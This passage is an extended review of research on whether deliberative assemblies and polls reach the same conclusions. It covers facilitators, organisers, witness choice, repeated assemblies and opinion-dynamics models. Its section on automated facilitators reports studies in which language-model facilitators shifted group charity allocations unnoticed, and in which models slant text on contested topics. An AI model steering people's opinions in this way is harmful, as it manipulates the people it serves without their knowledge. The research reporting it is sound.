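Opponents of immigration whose group included an immigrant moved 0.80 points further in favour of immigration than the group's mix of opinions alone would predict, though this estimate is rough because it is based on only 28 people. In *Internal dynamics at work*, a review of research on such groups, Lindell (2023) considers the scarcity of immigrants in the discussions an important reason why some participants became more hostile to immigration.

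Lindell, Bächtiger and colleagues (2017), in *What drives the polarisation and moderation of opinions?*, compared the participants who became more extreme with those who became more moderate. Both had similar social backgrounds and cognitive and emotional profiles. If personal traits don't predict which way someone moves, the other group members and what they happened to say become more plausible explanations, although random noise in the surveys would produce the same pattern.

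### Which features limit the effect of composition?

Lindell credits discussion rules, trained moderators and balanced information with reducing polarization. Luskin and colleagues also emphasize that deliberative polls require no joint decision, discourage people from announcing which policy they prefer, and mix people at random. Most events adopt or omit several of these features at once, so their effects are hard to separate. Luskin and colleagues acknowledge that there is little systematic evidence on individual features.

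The best evidence concerns moderators and rules. Kimmo Grönlund and other Finnish researchers ran an experiment on the status of the Swedish language in Finland, with 202 people in 31 like-minded groups. About half the groups had a facilitator and rules that asked for reasons, reflection and respect. The others talked freely, with a researcher present who did not intervene. Everyone received the same balanced briefing. Opinions polarized only in the groups that talked freely, so the briefing alone was not enough to prevent polarization among people who agreed.

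Farrar and Green's team found that active moderators had no more effect than passive ones, but this doesn't necessarily conflict with the Finnish result. The team's groups were random, so there was less one-sidedness for a moderator to correct. Another possible explanation is that the rules matter more than how often the moderator speaks. The Finnish experiment introduced facilitators and rules together, so it can't separate their effects.

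Balanced briefings should reduce polarization if it comes from a one-sided stock of arguments. In the immigration experiment, participants answered 43 per cent of factual questions correctly before the briefing and 63 per cent at the end, with similar gains in all four sets of groups. But people who learned more facts didn't change their opinions more than others did. The questions tested facts such as the unemployment rate among immigrants, not whether people had encountered new arguments, so the briefing may have influenced opinions in ways the quiz didn't measure.

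Keeping opinions private should help if polarization comes from social comparison, but Farrar and Green's team found that revealing people's opinions to their group made no difference. Revealing them might still matter in a more one-sided group. Private questionnaires at the end, which the AmericaSpeaks event also used, remove the pressure to pretend to agree, but they don't stop people from sincerely adopting the opinions of those around them. None of these experiments compared groups that had to reach a decision with otherwise identical groups that didn't, a gap that matters most for citizens' assemblies.

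Mixing people at random has a more predictable benefit, because it works even if they remain just as easy to influence. If c is 0.3, a person whose companions average 0.8 will finish 0.18 higher than if they averaged 0.2. With opinions as varied as in the earlier example, the averages of two random sets of nine companions will typically differ by only about 0.1 to 0.15, so which set she gets changes her final opinion by less than 0.05. Each companion influences her just as much in a random group, but their leanings mostly cancel out.

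## How much of the outcome comes from the facilitator and the organisers?

In a random group, the other members' leanings mostly cancel out, but there is usually only one facilitator, so nothing in the group offsets the facilitator's influence. Researchers couldn't separate this influence from others at the table in the AmericaSpeaks data. Isolating it requires having each facilitator lead several groups, then comparing groups that shared a facilitator with groups that didn't.

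### Forty-one leaders in São Tomé and Príncipe

In 2004 the UN Development Programme organised a national forum on economic priorities in São Tomé and Príncipe, an island state off the west coast of Africa. Citizens met in 148 groups to discuss 12 questions. The organisers drew 41 discussion leaders from among public officials and civil society leaders, and assigned them to groups at random. Humphreys, Masters and Sandbu (2006), in *The Role of Leaders in Democratic Deliberations*, used the results to measure how far a group's answers depended on who led it. The idea is to divide each answer into three parts:

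group's answer = average of all groups + effect of the leader + everything else about the group.

Leaders were assigned to groups at random, so no leader was more likely than another to get the fishing villages or the groups that already wanted better roads. Each leader ran three or four groups on average. If groups with the same leader gave more similar answers than groups with different leaders, the leader is the most likely reason.

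Which leader a group had explained about a fifth of the variance between groups on the median question, and more than a third of it on one in three questions. It also explained two thirds of the variance in whether a group reportedly reached consensus.

These percentages are easy to misread, because calculating a separate average for each of 41 leaders will seem to explain some of the variance even if leaders have no influence. With 148 groups, the share of variance explained (the R squared) would average 40/147, or 27 per cent, by chance alone. A raw figure of a fifth would therefore be no evidence of influence, but a fifth after adjusting for the number of leaders would be a substantial effect. The figure of two thirds for consensus is far above the chance level whether or not it has been adjusted. If it is the raw share, the adjusted share is still 54 per cent. The data published by Humphreys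 and colleagues come with a note on interpreting the R squared.

But the result on consensus is also the most open to another explanation, because the leaders recorded the answers themselves. After identical discussions, one leader might report a consensus and another a disagreement.

The method can also miss influence that all leaders exert in the same direction, since it detects only differences between leaders. If every leader preferred schools to roads and pushed their groups two points toward schools on a ten-point scale, all 148 groups would shift, but the leader's identity would explain none of the variance. Officials and civil society leaders may well have shared some opinions that other citizens did not.

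*Who Moderates the Moderators?* (Spada and Vreeland, 2013) reports that answers also tended to move toward the leader's own preferences. The leaders stated those preferences a week after the discussions, so some of them may have picked up opinions from their groups. Humphreys and colleagues thought this unlikely, because it would require leaders who were both very influential and very easily influenced. But leaders could be moderately influential and moderately easily influenced, in which case the results would overstate their influence, though some of it would be real.

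There are at least four ways in which a leader could affect the recorded answer:

- by persuading people, with arguments or with information they didn't have
- through status, if people defer to an official or tell him what they think he wants to hear
- by running the meeting, which includes explaining the question, choosing who speaks and deciding when the group has finished
- by writing down something other than what the group concluded.

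Misreporting changes the record but not anyone's opinion, so it would not be path dependence in the deliberation itself. Deference could change opinions or only the record, depending on whether people come to believe what they say. The variance figures combine all four.

Participants also received no balanced set of arguments, so they depended more on whatever the leader chose to mention. The São Tomé results are therefore better evidence about public consultations with little preparation than about deliberative polls.

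### Three short statements at Yale

Spada and Vreeland tested persuasion more directly, by deciding in advance what moderators would say. In 2007, 107 students on a politics course at Yale had to set two of the course's requirements by majority vote. The votes were binding, and the students didn't know they were in an experiment. The researchers randomly assigned them to 24 groups of four to six, each with a graduate student as moderator. Each group discussed the writing requirement for 15 minutes and voted by secret ballot, then did the same for the exam requirement.

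Some moderators expressed no opinion. Others read out three short statements in favour of one option, at the start, halfway through and just before the vote. Otherwise they could only nod or shake their heads. Some of the statements, for instance, argued for one short paper and one long one instead of three short ones, on the grounds that finding ideas was the hardest part of the assignment and that students could use the short paper as a draft of the long one. All the scripts drew on information that the professor had given the whole class. Several moderators felt so constrained by the scripts that they doubted they were having any influence.

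| Decision | Support for the popular option with a neutral moderator | Change when the moderator argued against it | Change when the moderator argued for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing requirement | 83% | −20.5 points | +14 points |
| Exam requirement | 94% | −19.8 points | +6 points |

Arguing for the popular exam option had less effect, but support for it was already at 94 per cent and rose to 100. The researchers had balanced the moderators' positions, so their influence cancelled out across groups and didn't change the result for the class as a whole. If all the moderators had argued for the same side and opinion had been closer to even, a 20-point effect would have decided the result.

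After adjustment for students' initial preferences, the effects of arguing for the less popular option were 23 and 22 points, each more than three times its standard error. Those standard errors were calculated as if the students were independent, although each moderator addressed a whole group. If votes within a group had a correlation of 0.2, the true standard errors would be about 30 per cent larger. The effects would still be about two and a half times their standard errors, so they are unlikely to be due to chance.

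The secret ballot rules out misreporting and makes it less likely that students voted merely to please the moderator. But each script combined arguments with an endorsement, and the experiment can't separate their effects. If the arguments swayed the students, the students may have responded reasonably to a point that hadn't occurred to them. Their conclusions still depended on which moderator they got, since other students knew the same facts about the course and heard the opposite case.

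A turn-taking rule also affected the vote, at least in the first discussion. In some groups, chosen at random, nobody could speak twice until everyone had had a chance to speak. This rule raised the vote for the less popular writing requirement by 17 points, whatever the moderator said. That effect was almost as large as the effect of a moderator who openly took sides, although the rule favours neither option on its face. In the discussion of exams, the effect was in the same direction but was only 8 points, which could easily be chance. Spada and Vreeland suggest that the rule protected the minority.

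### Facilitators who keep their views to themselves

Moderators of real public meetings can be much less restrained than the ones at Yale. In 2009 Spada attended weekly meetings in Porto Alegre, Brazil, where residents help decide how to spend part of the city's budget. He saw moderators interrupt people, shout, and warn that critics of the city government would get no money for their projects. Spada and Vreeland therefore suspect that their experiment understates what happens in many public meetings.

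Deliberative polls, by contrast, train facilitators not to express opinions. There is much less evidence that such facilitators lead their groups to different conclusions. Farrar and Green's team found no difference between active and passive moderators. At Yale, 12 moderators each led between two and five groups, and Spada and Vreeland found no differences between the moderators after accounting for the script. With so few groups, they could have missed modest differences, but the result suggests that moderators' influence comes largely from what they choose to say.

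However, neutral facilitators may all influence their groups in the same way, and comparing them with one another would not reveal this. In São Tomé, for example, it would not have revealed a preference for schools that all the facilitators shared. Spada and Vreeland raise the possibility of a shared influence among professional moderators, who often have training in conflict resolution and want participants to enjoy the event. These moderators may prefer agreement to polarization and unintentionally encourage agreement. This could help explain why laboratory groups, which usually have no moderator, tend to polarize while groups in deliberative polls do not.

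To detect a shared influence of this kind, researchers need some groups with no facilitator. The Finnish experiment on the status of Swedish included such groups, and only those groups polarized. Neutral facilitation and discussion rules together can therefore change where a group ends up. Most organisers would consider this change an improvement, but that judgement depends on a view about how people ought to deliberate.

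Spada and Vreeland recommend several precautions, including warning participants that moderators can influence them, pairing moderators who hold opposing views, and assigning moderators to groups at random. Random assignment makes it harder for an interest group to place an ally in a group it wants to influence, and across many groups the moderators' individual leanings should roughly cancel. It is less useful for a citizens' assembly that holds much of its discussion in a single room under one chair, and it does not help with a leaning that all the moderators share.

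### What the organisers decide beforehand

Even if the facilitator has no influence, the organisers can affect the outcome through the question they set. In 2019 the French government convened 150 citizens, chosen by lot, and asked them how to cut the country's greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40 per cent from 1990 levels by 2030, in a spirit of social justice. The members could debate how to meet this target, but the target itself was part of their mandate. A group asked whether the target was right, or whether to put economic growth first, might have called different witnesses and made different recommendations.

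The list of options can matter as much as the question. The students at Yale chose between two writing requirements and two exam requirements, so discussion could not have led to a course without exams. A deliberative poll's questionnaire has the same effect, because it measures support only for the proposals the organisers thought of. Assembly members can usually add their own options, although the order of the votes may then affect the result.

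Organisers also choose the briefing and the witnesses. Different witnesses bring different evidence, so their effect need not count as path dependence. It does count if the question is what the public would conclude after considering all the evidence anyone could consult, because organisers usually select only a small part of it.

Aiming for "balance" does not tell organisers how to select witnesses. Suppose ten experts each have one independent argument about the airport, six for expansion and four against, and each argument doubles the odds in favour of its side. A resident who started at even odds and heard all ten would finish at four to one in favour. The organisers have time for only four witnesses. If they invite two from each side, she stays at even odds. If they draw four at random, she will end up against expansion about one time in eight. Every group at the event would hear the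 same four people, so the groups might agree with one another, and comparing them would not show that a different panel would have led them to a different conclusion.

Organisers have had little guidance on choices such as how to find and select witnesses, what role witnesses should play and in what format they should present evidence, according to Roberts and colleagues (2020) in *Experts and evidence in deliberation*. They studied three citizens' juries (small panels that question witnesses and then deliberate) on wind farms in Scotland, and compared them with nine others on environmental topics.

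An online event in Finland in March 2021 tested how much the choice and order of witnesses matter. Over a weekend, 70 people discussed the government's Covid-19 restrictions. Half questioned a law professor and a sociologist on Saturday, and a senior doctor and an epidemiologist on Sunday. The other half questioned the same two pairs in the reverse order. The law professor and the sociologist were more critical of strict measures, while the health experts were more worried about people ignoring the rules.

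By Saturday evening, each half had heard from only one pair of experts. Those who had heard from the health experts had become clearly more favourable to binding restrictions rather than recommendations. This change disappeared on Sunday after they heard from the lawyer and the sociologist. On a 0-to-50 index of support for five specific restrictions, the two halves' changes over the whole event differed by only about 0.35 points.

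This is encouraging evidence from a real discussion in which people could question the experts, but the event was too small for it to be conclusive. Scores on the index had a standard deviation of about 11.5 points. If people's first and last scores were correlated at 0.8, the standard error of the difference between the two halves would be about 1.7 points, even if participants were independent of each other. The data would then be compatible with an order effect of three points in either direction. The result for Saturday also gives some idea of what would have happened if the organisers had invited only the health experts.

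### Automated facilitators

Some organisers now use software to facilitate. Stanford's online platform hosted more than 30,000 people between 2018 and 2025, with no human moderator in the small groups. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) describes how participants join a visible queue, speak for up to 45 seconds at a time and vote on when to move to the next topic. The platform also sends private prompts to people who have been quiet. These prompts can suggest the arguments the group has discussed least, according to *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026).

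Gelauff and colleagues also describe a Finnish trial that randomly assigned people to meet in person with a human moderator, by video with a human moderator, or on the platform without one. Opinions shifted by similar amounts in all three groups. A trial in Nepal produced mostly similar results despite more technical problems. These trials suggest that replacing trained human facilitators with simple automated rules makes little difference to average opinions. They can't rule out that both influence opinions, because every group had some form of facilitation.

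Systems built on language models can intervene much more. The Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind researchers presented in 2024, writes statements meant to win a whole group's agreement. *Habermolt* (2026) reports that participants in a large British study preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators. The participants also almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt a particular view, according to *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026).

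But people may not notice that a facilitator is influencing them. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 675 people in groups of three discussed how to divide real money among charities. Each group had three five-minute text chats, one with no facilitator, one with an AI that summarised the discussion, and one with an AI that stepped in when it detected a problem such as premature agreement. Neither AI significantly increased agreement, but people gave the Global Fund for Women 3.8 percentage points less with the summarising AI than with no facilitator, and 5.5 points less with the other AI.

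In the transcripts, the AI facilitators often repeated the divisions that participants had proposed, including unusual ones. This may have influenced the result by giving those proposals more weight. Participants still preferred having an AI facilitator, and they reported more trust in the process in the conditions where it influenced the result.

Parisi and colleagues treat these shifts as exploratory, and the comparison was one of 18 (nine charities for each of two AI facilitators). Group members also tended to end up agreeing closely, so three people's allocations provide little more information than one person's. The result is a good reason to look for this kind of steering in future trials, but weak evidence about how common or how large it is.

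An AI that only asks questions may have less effect on where people end up. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, assigned 1,173 people to spend seven minutes with a chatbot that questioned them about their views, to write answers to fixed questions, or to watch an irrelevant video. Participants then discussed a policy in groups of three. Before the discussion, 30 per cent of those who had talked to the chatbot had changed their rating of the policy, compared with 17 per cent of those who had watched the video. By the end, people in both conditions had moved about equally far from their initial ratings (0.73 and 0.79 points on a seven-point scale), and in the same direction on average. The chatbot seems to have affected the timing of people's changes more than their final ratings.

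Conversations with an AI can push average opinion in the same direction as a deliberative poll. For *DeliberationBench* (2026), Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx had 4,088 Americans discuss policy proposals with one of six language models, using 65 proposals from four earlier deliberative polls. Proposals that gained support in the polls tended to gain it in these conversations too. The researchers found no sign of this among people who had talked to a model about travel instead. So some of the movement in deliberative polls probably comes from the arguments themselves, which people can encounter without a group or a human facilitator. But the polls also narrowed the average gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10, while the conversations left it about the same.

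The six models had similar effects on opinion, perhaps because they presented the merits of each proposal fairly, or perhaps because they shared a slant. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) reports that models from several popular families slant text on contested topics in particular directions when they draft or improve it. Such a slant matters more when one system runs every group. If 16 human facilitators have independent leanings with a standard deviation of four points, their average leaning has a standard deviation of one point. A single program with a four-point leaning would shift all 16 groups by four points, and the groups would still agree with one another.

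## Do separate assemblies given the same question reach the same answer?

If something influences every group at an event, researchers need a second event to detect it. Few organisers have repeated an event on purpose, but governments and companies have sometimes put nearly the same question to separate bodies of citizens. These cases are natural experiments in which nobody controlled how the events differed, so the comparison is less reliable when the events are less alike.

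### Assemblies on electoral reform

Between 2004 and 2007, British Columbia, the Netherlands and Ontario each asked a citizens' assembly to recommend a system for electing its legislature. The Dutch and Ontario organisers studied British Columbia's assembly and used the same three phases: learning, public hearings and deliberation. In 2024 the Canadian territory of Yukon held a shorter assembly on the same subject, whose 38 members met for eight days.

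The three Canadian governments used first past the post, in which the candidate with the most votes in a district wins. The Netherlands already used a proportional list system, in which each party's share of seats roughly matches its share of votes. The results below come from *BC-STV*, by the campaign group FairVote; the Dutch assembly's process report (Burgerforum Kiesstelsel, 2006); Rose's *The Ontario Citizens' Assembly on Electoral Reform* (2007); and Bürgerrat's *Yukon voters follow citizens' assembly* (2025).

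| Assembly | Recommendation | Support for the existing system in the final votes |
|---|---|---|
| British Columbia, 2004 | Single transferable vote | 11 of 153 |
| Netherlands, 2006 | Keep the list system, but let people vote for either a party or a person | 16 of 130 |
| Ontario, 2006–07 | Mixed member proportional | 16 of 103 |
| Yukon, 2024 | Ranked vote in each district | Consensus for change |

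All three Canadian assemblies rejected first past the post, but each chose a different replacement. British Columbia's chose the single transferable vote (STV), in which people rank candidates in districts that elect several members. Ontario's chose mixed member proportional (MMP), in which people vote once for a local member and once for a party, and extra seats bring each party closer to its share of the vote. Both systems are broadly proportional, so those two assemblies agreed on more than the need for change. Yukon's chose a ranked vote that elects one member per district and isn't proportional.

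The agreement on change may partly reflect who volunteered. Only about 6 per cent of the voters invited to the first three assemblies responded, and Rose, who was the Ontario assembly's academic director, thinks people with no interest in changing the system were probably less likely to accept. If an electorate is evenly split and supporters of reform are three times as likely to volunteer as opponents, three quarters of the assembly will want reform before the first lecture.

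### Why did British Columbia and Ontario differ?

British Columbia and Ontario are the closest match, since they had the same starting system and nearly the same programme. *When Citizens Decide* (2011), by Patrick Fournier and four colleagues, studies both assemblies along with the Dutch one. According to French (2012), in *Second Thoughts on the First Citizens Assemblies*, they attribute the different recommendations to members having "valued different objectives". If members arrived with those values, the two populations differed and path dependence need not have played a part. But members may have acquired some of their values at the assembly.

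There is some evidence that the assemblies' criteria influenced their choice of voting system. Ontario's members began with eight criteria from a committee of the provincial legislature, including effective parties and stable government, and added a ninth, simplicity and practicality. The British Columbia Citizens' Assembly, which recommended the single transferable vote (STV), emphasised local representation, proportionality and voter choice. STV suits an emphasis on voter choice because people can choose between candidates of the same party, whereas mixed-member proportional representation (MMP) gives parties a larger role. The legislature's list may therefore have influenced Ontario's choice of MMP, although its members could have reached the same view without it.

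Local politics also differed. In British Columbia, a party had won a majority of seats in 1996 with fewer votes than its rival, and in 2001 the opposition won only two seats. Ontario had no election results as dramatic. This difference could explain a stronger desire for reform in British Columbia, but it doesn't obviously explain a preference for STV over MMP. Hayward (2013), in *Citizens' Assemblies and Policy Reform in New Zealand*, reports that 57.7 per cent of British Columbia's voters backed the assembly's proposal in a 2005 referendum, but only 39 per cent backed it in 2009. Even a second assembly in the same province might therefore have started from different opinions if it had met a few years later.

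The teaching staff are another possible cause. French points out that British Columbia's members heard an early lecture by the research director, Kenneth Carty, that contrasted adversarial politics under first past the post with more consensual systems. An observer then found members of a discussion group already sympathetic to less adversarial politics. They may have felt that way before they arrived, since they had volunteered to consider reform.

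Fournier and his colleagues found no bias in how staff presented the options, but thought it hard to believe that the experts had no influence at all. Three of the five authors had taught at the assemblies: Carty in British Columbia, Jonathan Rose in Ontario and Henk van der Kolk in the Netherlands. In Ontario, 93 per cent of members considered the presentation very or somewhat unbiased. That is reassuring about the staff's conduct, but people who knew almost nothing about electoral systems beforehand were poorly placed to notice what a lecture had left out.

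Rose was also academic director of the Yukon assembly, according to Queen's University's *Electoral reform expert Jonathan Rose available for comment on Yukon plebiscite vote* (2025). This allows a rough check on his influence, because the two assemblies chose quite different systems even though he was lead teacher at both. The difference counts against the idea that members simply adopt their teacher's favourite, unless his views changed in the 17 years between the assemblies. He may still have had a subtler influence on which considerations members thought important.

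Voting procedure probably mattered less. The Dutch assembly's rule requiring a two-thirds majority to keep the existing system favoured change, but support for keeping it was far below half. The assembly had preferred its eventual recommendation to a milder reform by 102 votes to 21. British Columbia's assembly preferred STV to MMP by 123 to 31. With margins this large, reordering the final votes would hardly have changed the results, though earlier choices about which systems to develop could have.

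The most suggestive evidence of path dependence concerns timing. Hayward, citing Fournier and his colleagues, reports that British Columbia's members shifted from MMP to STV during the deliberation phase. If they had stopped earlier, they might have recommended MMP, as Ontario's assembly did. British Columbia's members also had a summer between hearing from the public and deliberating, while Ontario's moved on almost immediately and had only four weekends for the substance of their decision. Rose writes that Ontario's members felt rushed. They spent two of those weekends designing their version of MMP, which required fifteen design decisions, compared with six for STV. More time might have led them to reconsider, as British Columbia's members did, or might only have confirmed their choice.

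French doubts that any other representative assembly in British Columbia would also have chosen STV, and the vote of 123 to 31 doesn't settle the question. If the members had made up their minds independently, a second random assembly would almost certainly have had a majority for STV too. But they had attended the same lectures and talked to one another for months, so the whole assembly counts as one observation.

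### Eight polls in Texas

Between 1996 and 1998, eight Texas electricity companies held deliberative polls on how to meet their customers' future needs. Each drew a random sample of about 175 to 250 customers from its own area. The polls had much the same format and main options, but the speakers, the exact questions and some of the materials differed. Five of these polls provided the data on shared dimensions described earlier. *Listening to Customers* (Lehr, Guild and colleagues, 2003) compares the results of all eight.

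Before deliberating, more than half of customers in most areas wanted their company to pursue renewable energy first, while between 5 and 25 per cent put energy efficiency first. After deliberation, the share putting efficiency first rose in all eight polls. If each poll had been equally likely to move in either direction, all eight would have moved the same way less than 1 per cent of the time. From watching more than 100 small-group discussions, Lehr and colleagues think customers realised that renewables couldn't meet all their needs and that efficiency was cheap and easy to adopt.

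The polls moved toward renewables on some questions but not others. The share of customers whose first choice was renewables fell in many polls, sometimes steeply. But the share willing to pay more for renewable energy rose from 52 to 84 per cent on average, according to The Texas Tribune's *How Public Got Behind TX Wind Power* (2013). In Houston, support for using more renewable energy rose from 51 to 76 per cent, according to UT Austin's *Houston residents show dramatic shift in opinion about future energy sources* (1998). Customers seem to have become keener on renewables while often deciding that another option should come first.

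The polls did not all reach the same first choice. Renewables won in Houston, while conservation (efficiency) won in the other four polls with full rankings. The median extra monthly payment that customers would accept for renewables ranged from $1 to $5 across the eight polls before discussion and from $1.50 to $6.50 afterwards, so the areas did not clearly converge. Within the polls, people with extreme answers tended to move toward the middle after discussion. The remaining differences between areas are understandable, since the areas differed in income and air pollution.

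Lehr and colleagues conclude that the process was stable and replicable. They note that the general pattern of answers stayed the same when the speakers changed, which is evidence that a charismatic expert had not swayed people. But they had helped conduct the polls, and no company tried a substantially different procedure. The results show that this kind of weekend reliably raised support for efficiency in Texas, but not whether another reasonable briefing would have done the same.

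### Panels working in parallel

In March 2008, the US National Citizens' Technology Forum asked 74 people at six universities across the country to consider technologies that might enhance human abilities, such as brain implants. Everyone received the same 61-page background document and met in person at their own site for one weekend at the start of the month and another at the end (Hamlett, Cobb and Guston 2008, *National Citizens' Technology Forum*). Each site had its own facilitators and wrote its own recommendations by consensus.

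Hamlett and colleagues identify twelve themes in the six reports and count how many sites raised each one.

| Sites raising the theme | Themes |
|---|---|
| 6 of 6 | Effective regulation; informing the public |
| 5 of 6 | Fair access; treating disease before enhancing people; safety monitoring; development and investment |
| 4 of 6 | Ethics in decision-making; privacy; health insurance |
| 3 of 6 | Military uses; environmental harm; the right to refuse |

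This is considerable overlap, but the two unanimous themes aren't necessarily special. The sites raised these themes 53 times out of a possible 72. If every site had had the same 74 per cent chance of raising each theme, about two themes would have appeared at all six sites, four at five sites, four at four sites and two at three sites, which is close to what happened. The list also leaves out anything that fewer than three sites raised, so it makes the reports look more alike than they were. But a site that didn't mention privacy wasn't necessarily against protecting it.

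The sites disagreed more about what to do. All six were worried about regulation, but some wanted a new agency and others wanted to strengthen the existing Food and Drug Administration. The panels were also not really separate, because between the two weekends participants from all six sites met online for nine two-hour sessions, where they discussed the subject together and questioned the same experts. Some of the agreement could therefore come from one site persuading another. The panels also had similar political leanings, since organisers recruited through advertisements and only 9 per cent of participants were Republicans.

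Later events have used a similar design. CSPO (2022), a report from a research centre at Arizona State University, describes four forums on human genome editing, three in person in Boston, Phoenix and Waco, and one online. Any difference between the online forum and the others could come from the format or the participants.

In 2015, Jennifer Roberts and Oliver Escobar described three Scottish citizens' juries on wind farms, held in separate communities with different experience of wind power. The juries' task was to propose principles for deciding about wind farms, not to approve or reject a particular one. Agreement is easier on principles, because two juries could both say that a wind farm should benefit local people and still disagree about whether a given payment to the village was enough.

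### Choosing a principle of justice

Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer's experiments, collected in *Choosing Justice* (1992), came closer to true repetition. Dozens of groups, mostly of five students, went through a similar procedure in the United States, Canada and Poland. Participants learned about four principles for distributing income, then discussed which to adopt. Their pay depended on the group's choice and on a random draw that assigned each person an income class, so nobody knew in advance whether they would be rich or poor. The experiments tested the philosopher John Rawls's theory that people choosing under such uncertainty would give priority to the worst off.

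The four principles were to

- make the lowest income as high as possible, which is close to Rawls's own principle
- make the average income as high as possible
- make the average as high as possible while keeping the lowest income above a floor
- make the average as high as possible while limiting the gap between the highest and lowest incomes.

Nearly four in five groups chose to maximize average income with a guaranteed minimum. About one in eight chose to maximize the average without any constraint, most of the rest limited the gap between the highest and lowest incomes, and almost none chose Rawls's principle. Two groups picked at random would choose the same principle a little under two thirds of the time, compared with a quarter if all four principles were equally likely. This is strong evidence that groups tend toward the same answer.

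But the list of options makes the agreement look more precise than it is. Suppose a group can choose among three societies, with incomes given in thousands of dollars.

| Society | Lowest income | Average income |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 30 |
| B | 12 | 27 |
| C | 14 | 20 |

Maximising the average selects A, as does a floor of 4. A floor of 10 selects B, and a floor of 13 selects C, as does Rawls's principle. Groups that chose a floor had to set its level themselves, so two groups could adopt the same principle and still want different societies. "The average with a floor" is a range of principles, with maximising the average at one end and Rawls's principle at the other.

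The menu may also have encouraged agreement by including an obvious compromise. A participant who cares mainly about the average and another who cares mainly about the poor can both accept a floor. Without that option, they would have had to persuade each other or find a different compromise. A menu that included equal incomes, or pay according to effort or need, might have divided the groups further. But the menu can't be the whole explanation, because limiting the gap between rich and poor is also a compromise, and few groups chose it. It seems that people in these three countries tended to want both a high average and protection for the poor, but it doesn't follow that they agreed on how to trade one against the other.

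### Broad direction and specific choice

Separate groups agreed more on a general direction than on a specific choice in every case that allows the comparison. The Canadian assemblies agreed on replacing first past the post but not on what should replace it. Participants moved toward efficiency in all the Texas polls, but their first choice was not the same in every poll. The technology panels agreed that regulation mattered but not on who should do it.

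Some of this pattern arises because broad questions have fewer possible answers, which makes agreement by chance more likely. Three assemblies that each tossed a coin between keeping and replacing their electoral system would all agree 25 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent if each picked at random from five systems. More agreement on the broad question therefore doesn't by itself show that the arguments determine the answer.

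A more substantial reason may be that an objection to the existing system supports every alternative that avoids the problem, so people can agree on change while preferring different replacements. The advantages of those replacements may be nearly equal. The experiments on early leads suggested that accidents matter most when options are close in appeal, and discussion can turn a small lead into a large majority. British Columbia's late move from MMP to STV would fit this account, but a steady accumulation of good arguments for STV could also explain it.

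To tell these explanations apart, organisers would have to divide a random sample of one population into separate assemblies and give them the same question, materials and programme at the same time. None of the electoral assemblies, Texas polls or multi-site panels meets this standard. The justice experiments come close, but they involved short laboratory sessions, not weeks of study. The German planning cell format has much of the right structure, because several groups of about 25 randomly chosen citizens follow the same programme over several days, but organisers usually merge the groups' recommendations into one report, which makes it hard to see where the groups disagreed.

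## Does longer deliberation make the starting point matter less?

British Columbia's assembly might have recommended a different voting system if it had stopped earlier, so extra time can change a group's conclusion. It is harder to tell whether extra time also brings groups with different starting points to the same conclusion, because hardly anyone has observed the same long deliberation run more than once. Mathematical models can simulate deliberations of any length, but their results depend on assumptions about how people influence one another.

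### Averaging one another's opinions

The statistician Morris DeGroot introduced one of the simplest models of deliberation in 1974. In it, each person repeatedly replaces her opinion with a weighted average of her own and those of the people she talks to, and the weights never change (Wolitzky 2022, *The DeGroot Learning Model*).

Suppose two people, A and B, rate airport expansion from 0 to 1. A weighs both opinions equally, while B is more stubborn and gives A's opinion a weight of only a quarter. In each round,

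- A_new = ½A + ½B
- B_new = ¼A + ¾B.

If A starts at 0 and B at 1, they reach 0.5 and 0.75 after one round, and about 0.63 and 0.69 after two. The gap shrinks by three quarters each round, and they end up agreeing on 2/3. If A starts at 1 and B at 0, they end up agreeing on 1/3.

Each pair has one supporter and one opponent, and the only difference is which of them is stubborn. More rounds can't bring the two results together, because (A + 2B)/3 stays the same in every round. The starting opinions and the weights therefore determine the conclusion.

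The early leads that van de Rijt studied wore off because each new person gave some weight to her own unaided preference. A and B draw only on each other. Suppose they also reread the briefing in every round, both think it supports a rating of 0.5, and give that rating a tenth of the weight. The difference between the two possible results then shrinks by 10 per cent a round, and after 22 rounds only a tenth of it is left. This works only if both read the briefing the same way. If the supporter thinks it justifies 0.7 and the opponent 0.3, where they started still affects where they finish.

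### Listening only to people who are close

People in DeGroot's model keep listening to each other however much they disagree, but in bounded-confidence models they ignore anyone whose opinion is too far from their own. *Opinion formation and distribution in a bounded confidence model on various networks* (2017) describes a common version, the Deffuant model, in which randomly chosen pairs meet and compromise only if their opinions differ by less than a fixed limit. In the simplest case, both people adopt the average of their two opinions.

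Suppose three people start with opinions at 0, 0.4 and 0.8, and two people can influence each other only if their opinions differ by no more than 0.45. The people at 0 and 0.8 are too far apart to influence each other, so the result depends on which of them talks to the person in the middle first.

| First pair to compromise | Final opinions | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0.4 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.8 | 0.4 |
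| 0.4 and 0.8 | 0, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.4 |

Either way, the remaining gap is 0.6, which exceeds the limit, so nobody moves again. *Opinion groups formation and dynamics* (2012) describes the same kind of frozen state in larger simulated groups. The average is the same in both cases because a compromise doesn't change the average of the two people who make it. A deliberative poll that reported only average opinion would therefore not show the difference. An assembly would vote two to one against expansion in one case and two to one for it in the other.

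The order of conversations stops mattering here if the limit is above 0.6, because all three people then eventually agree on 0.4. They can also reach 0.4 with the original limit if they compromise more slowly, for example if each person moves only a tenth of the way toward the other and the person in the middle talks to her two neighbours in turn. She then stays close enough to both to keep talking with them. If real groups behave at all like this, a facilitator who keeps opponents listening to each other makes the result less dependent on who talks first.

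Large populations are more predictable than small groups. *Persuasion dynamics* reports that simulated opinions settle into a few large clusters, roughly 1/(2d) of them if opinions run from 0 to 1 and the limit is d. Two different ways of scheduling the meetings produced similar clusters. But a small group at a deliberative poll has far fewer members than these populations, so its outcome is less predictable.

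### When shared evidence washes out the start

The people in these models react to opinions and have no evidence of their own. In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a more encouraging result about people who learn from the same evidence.

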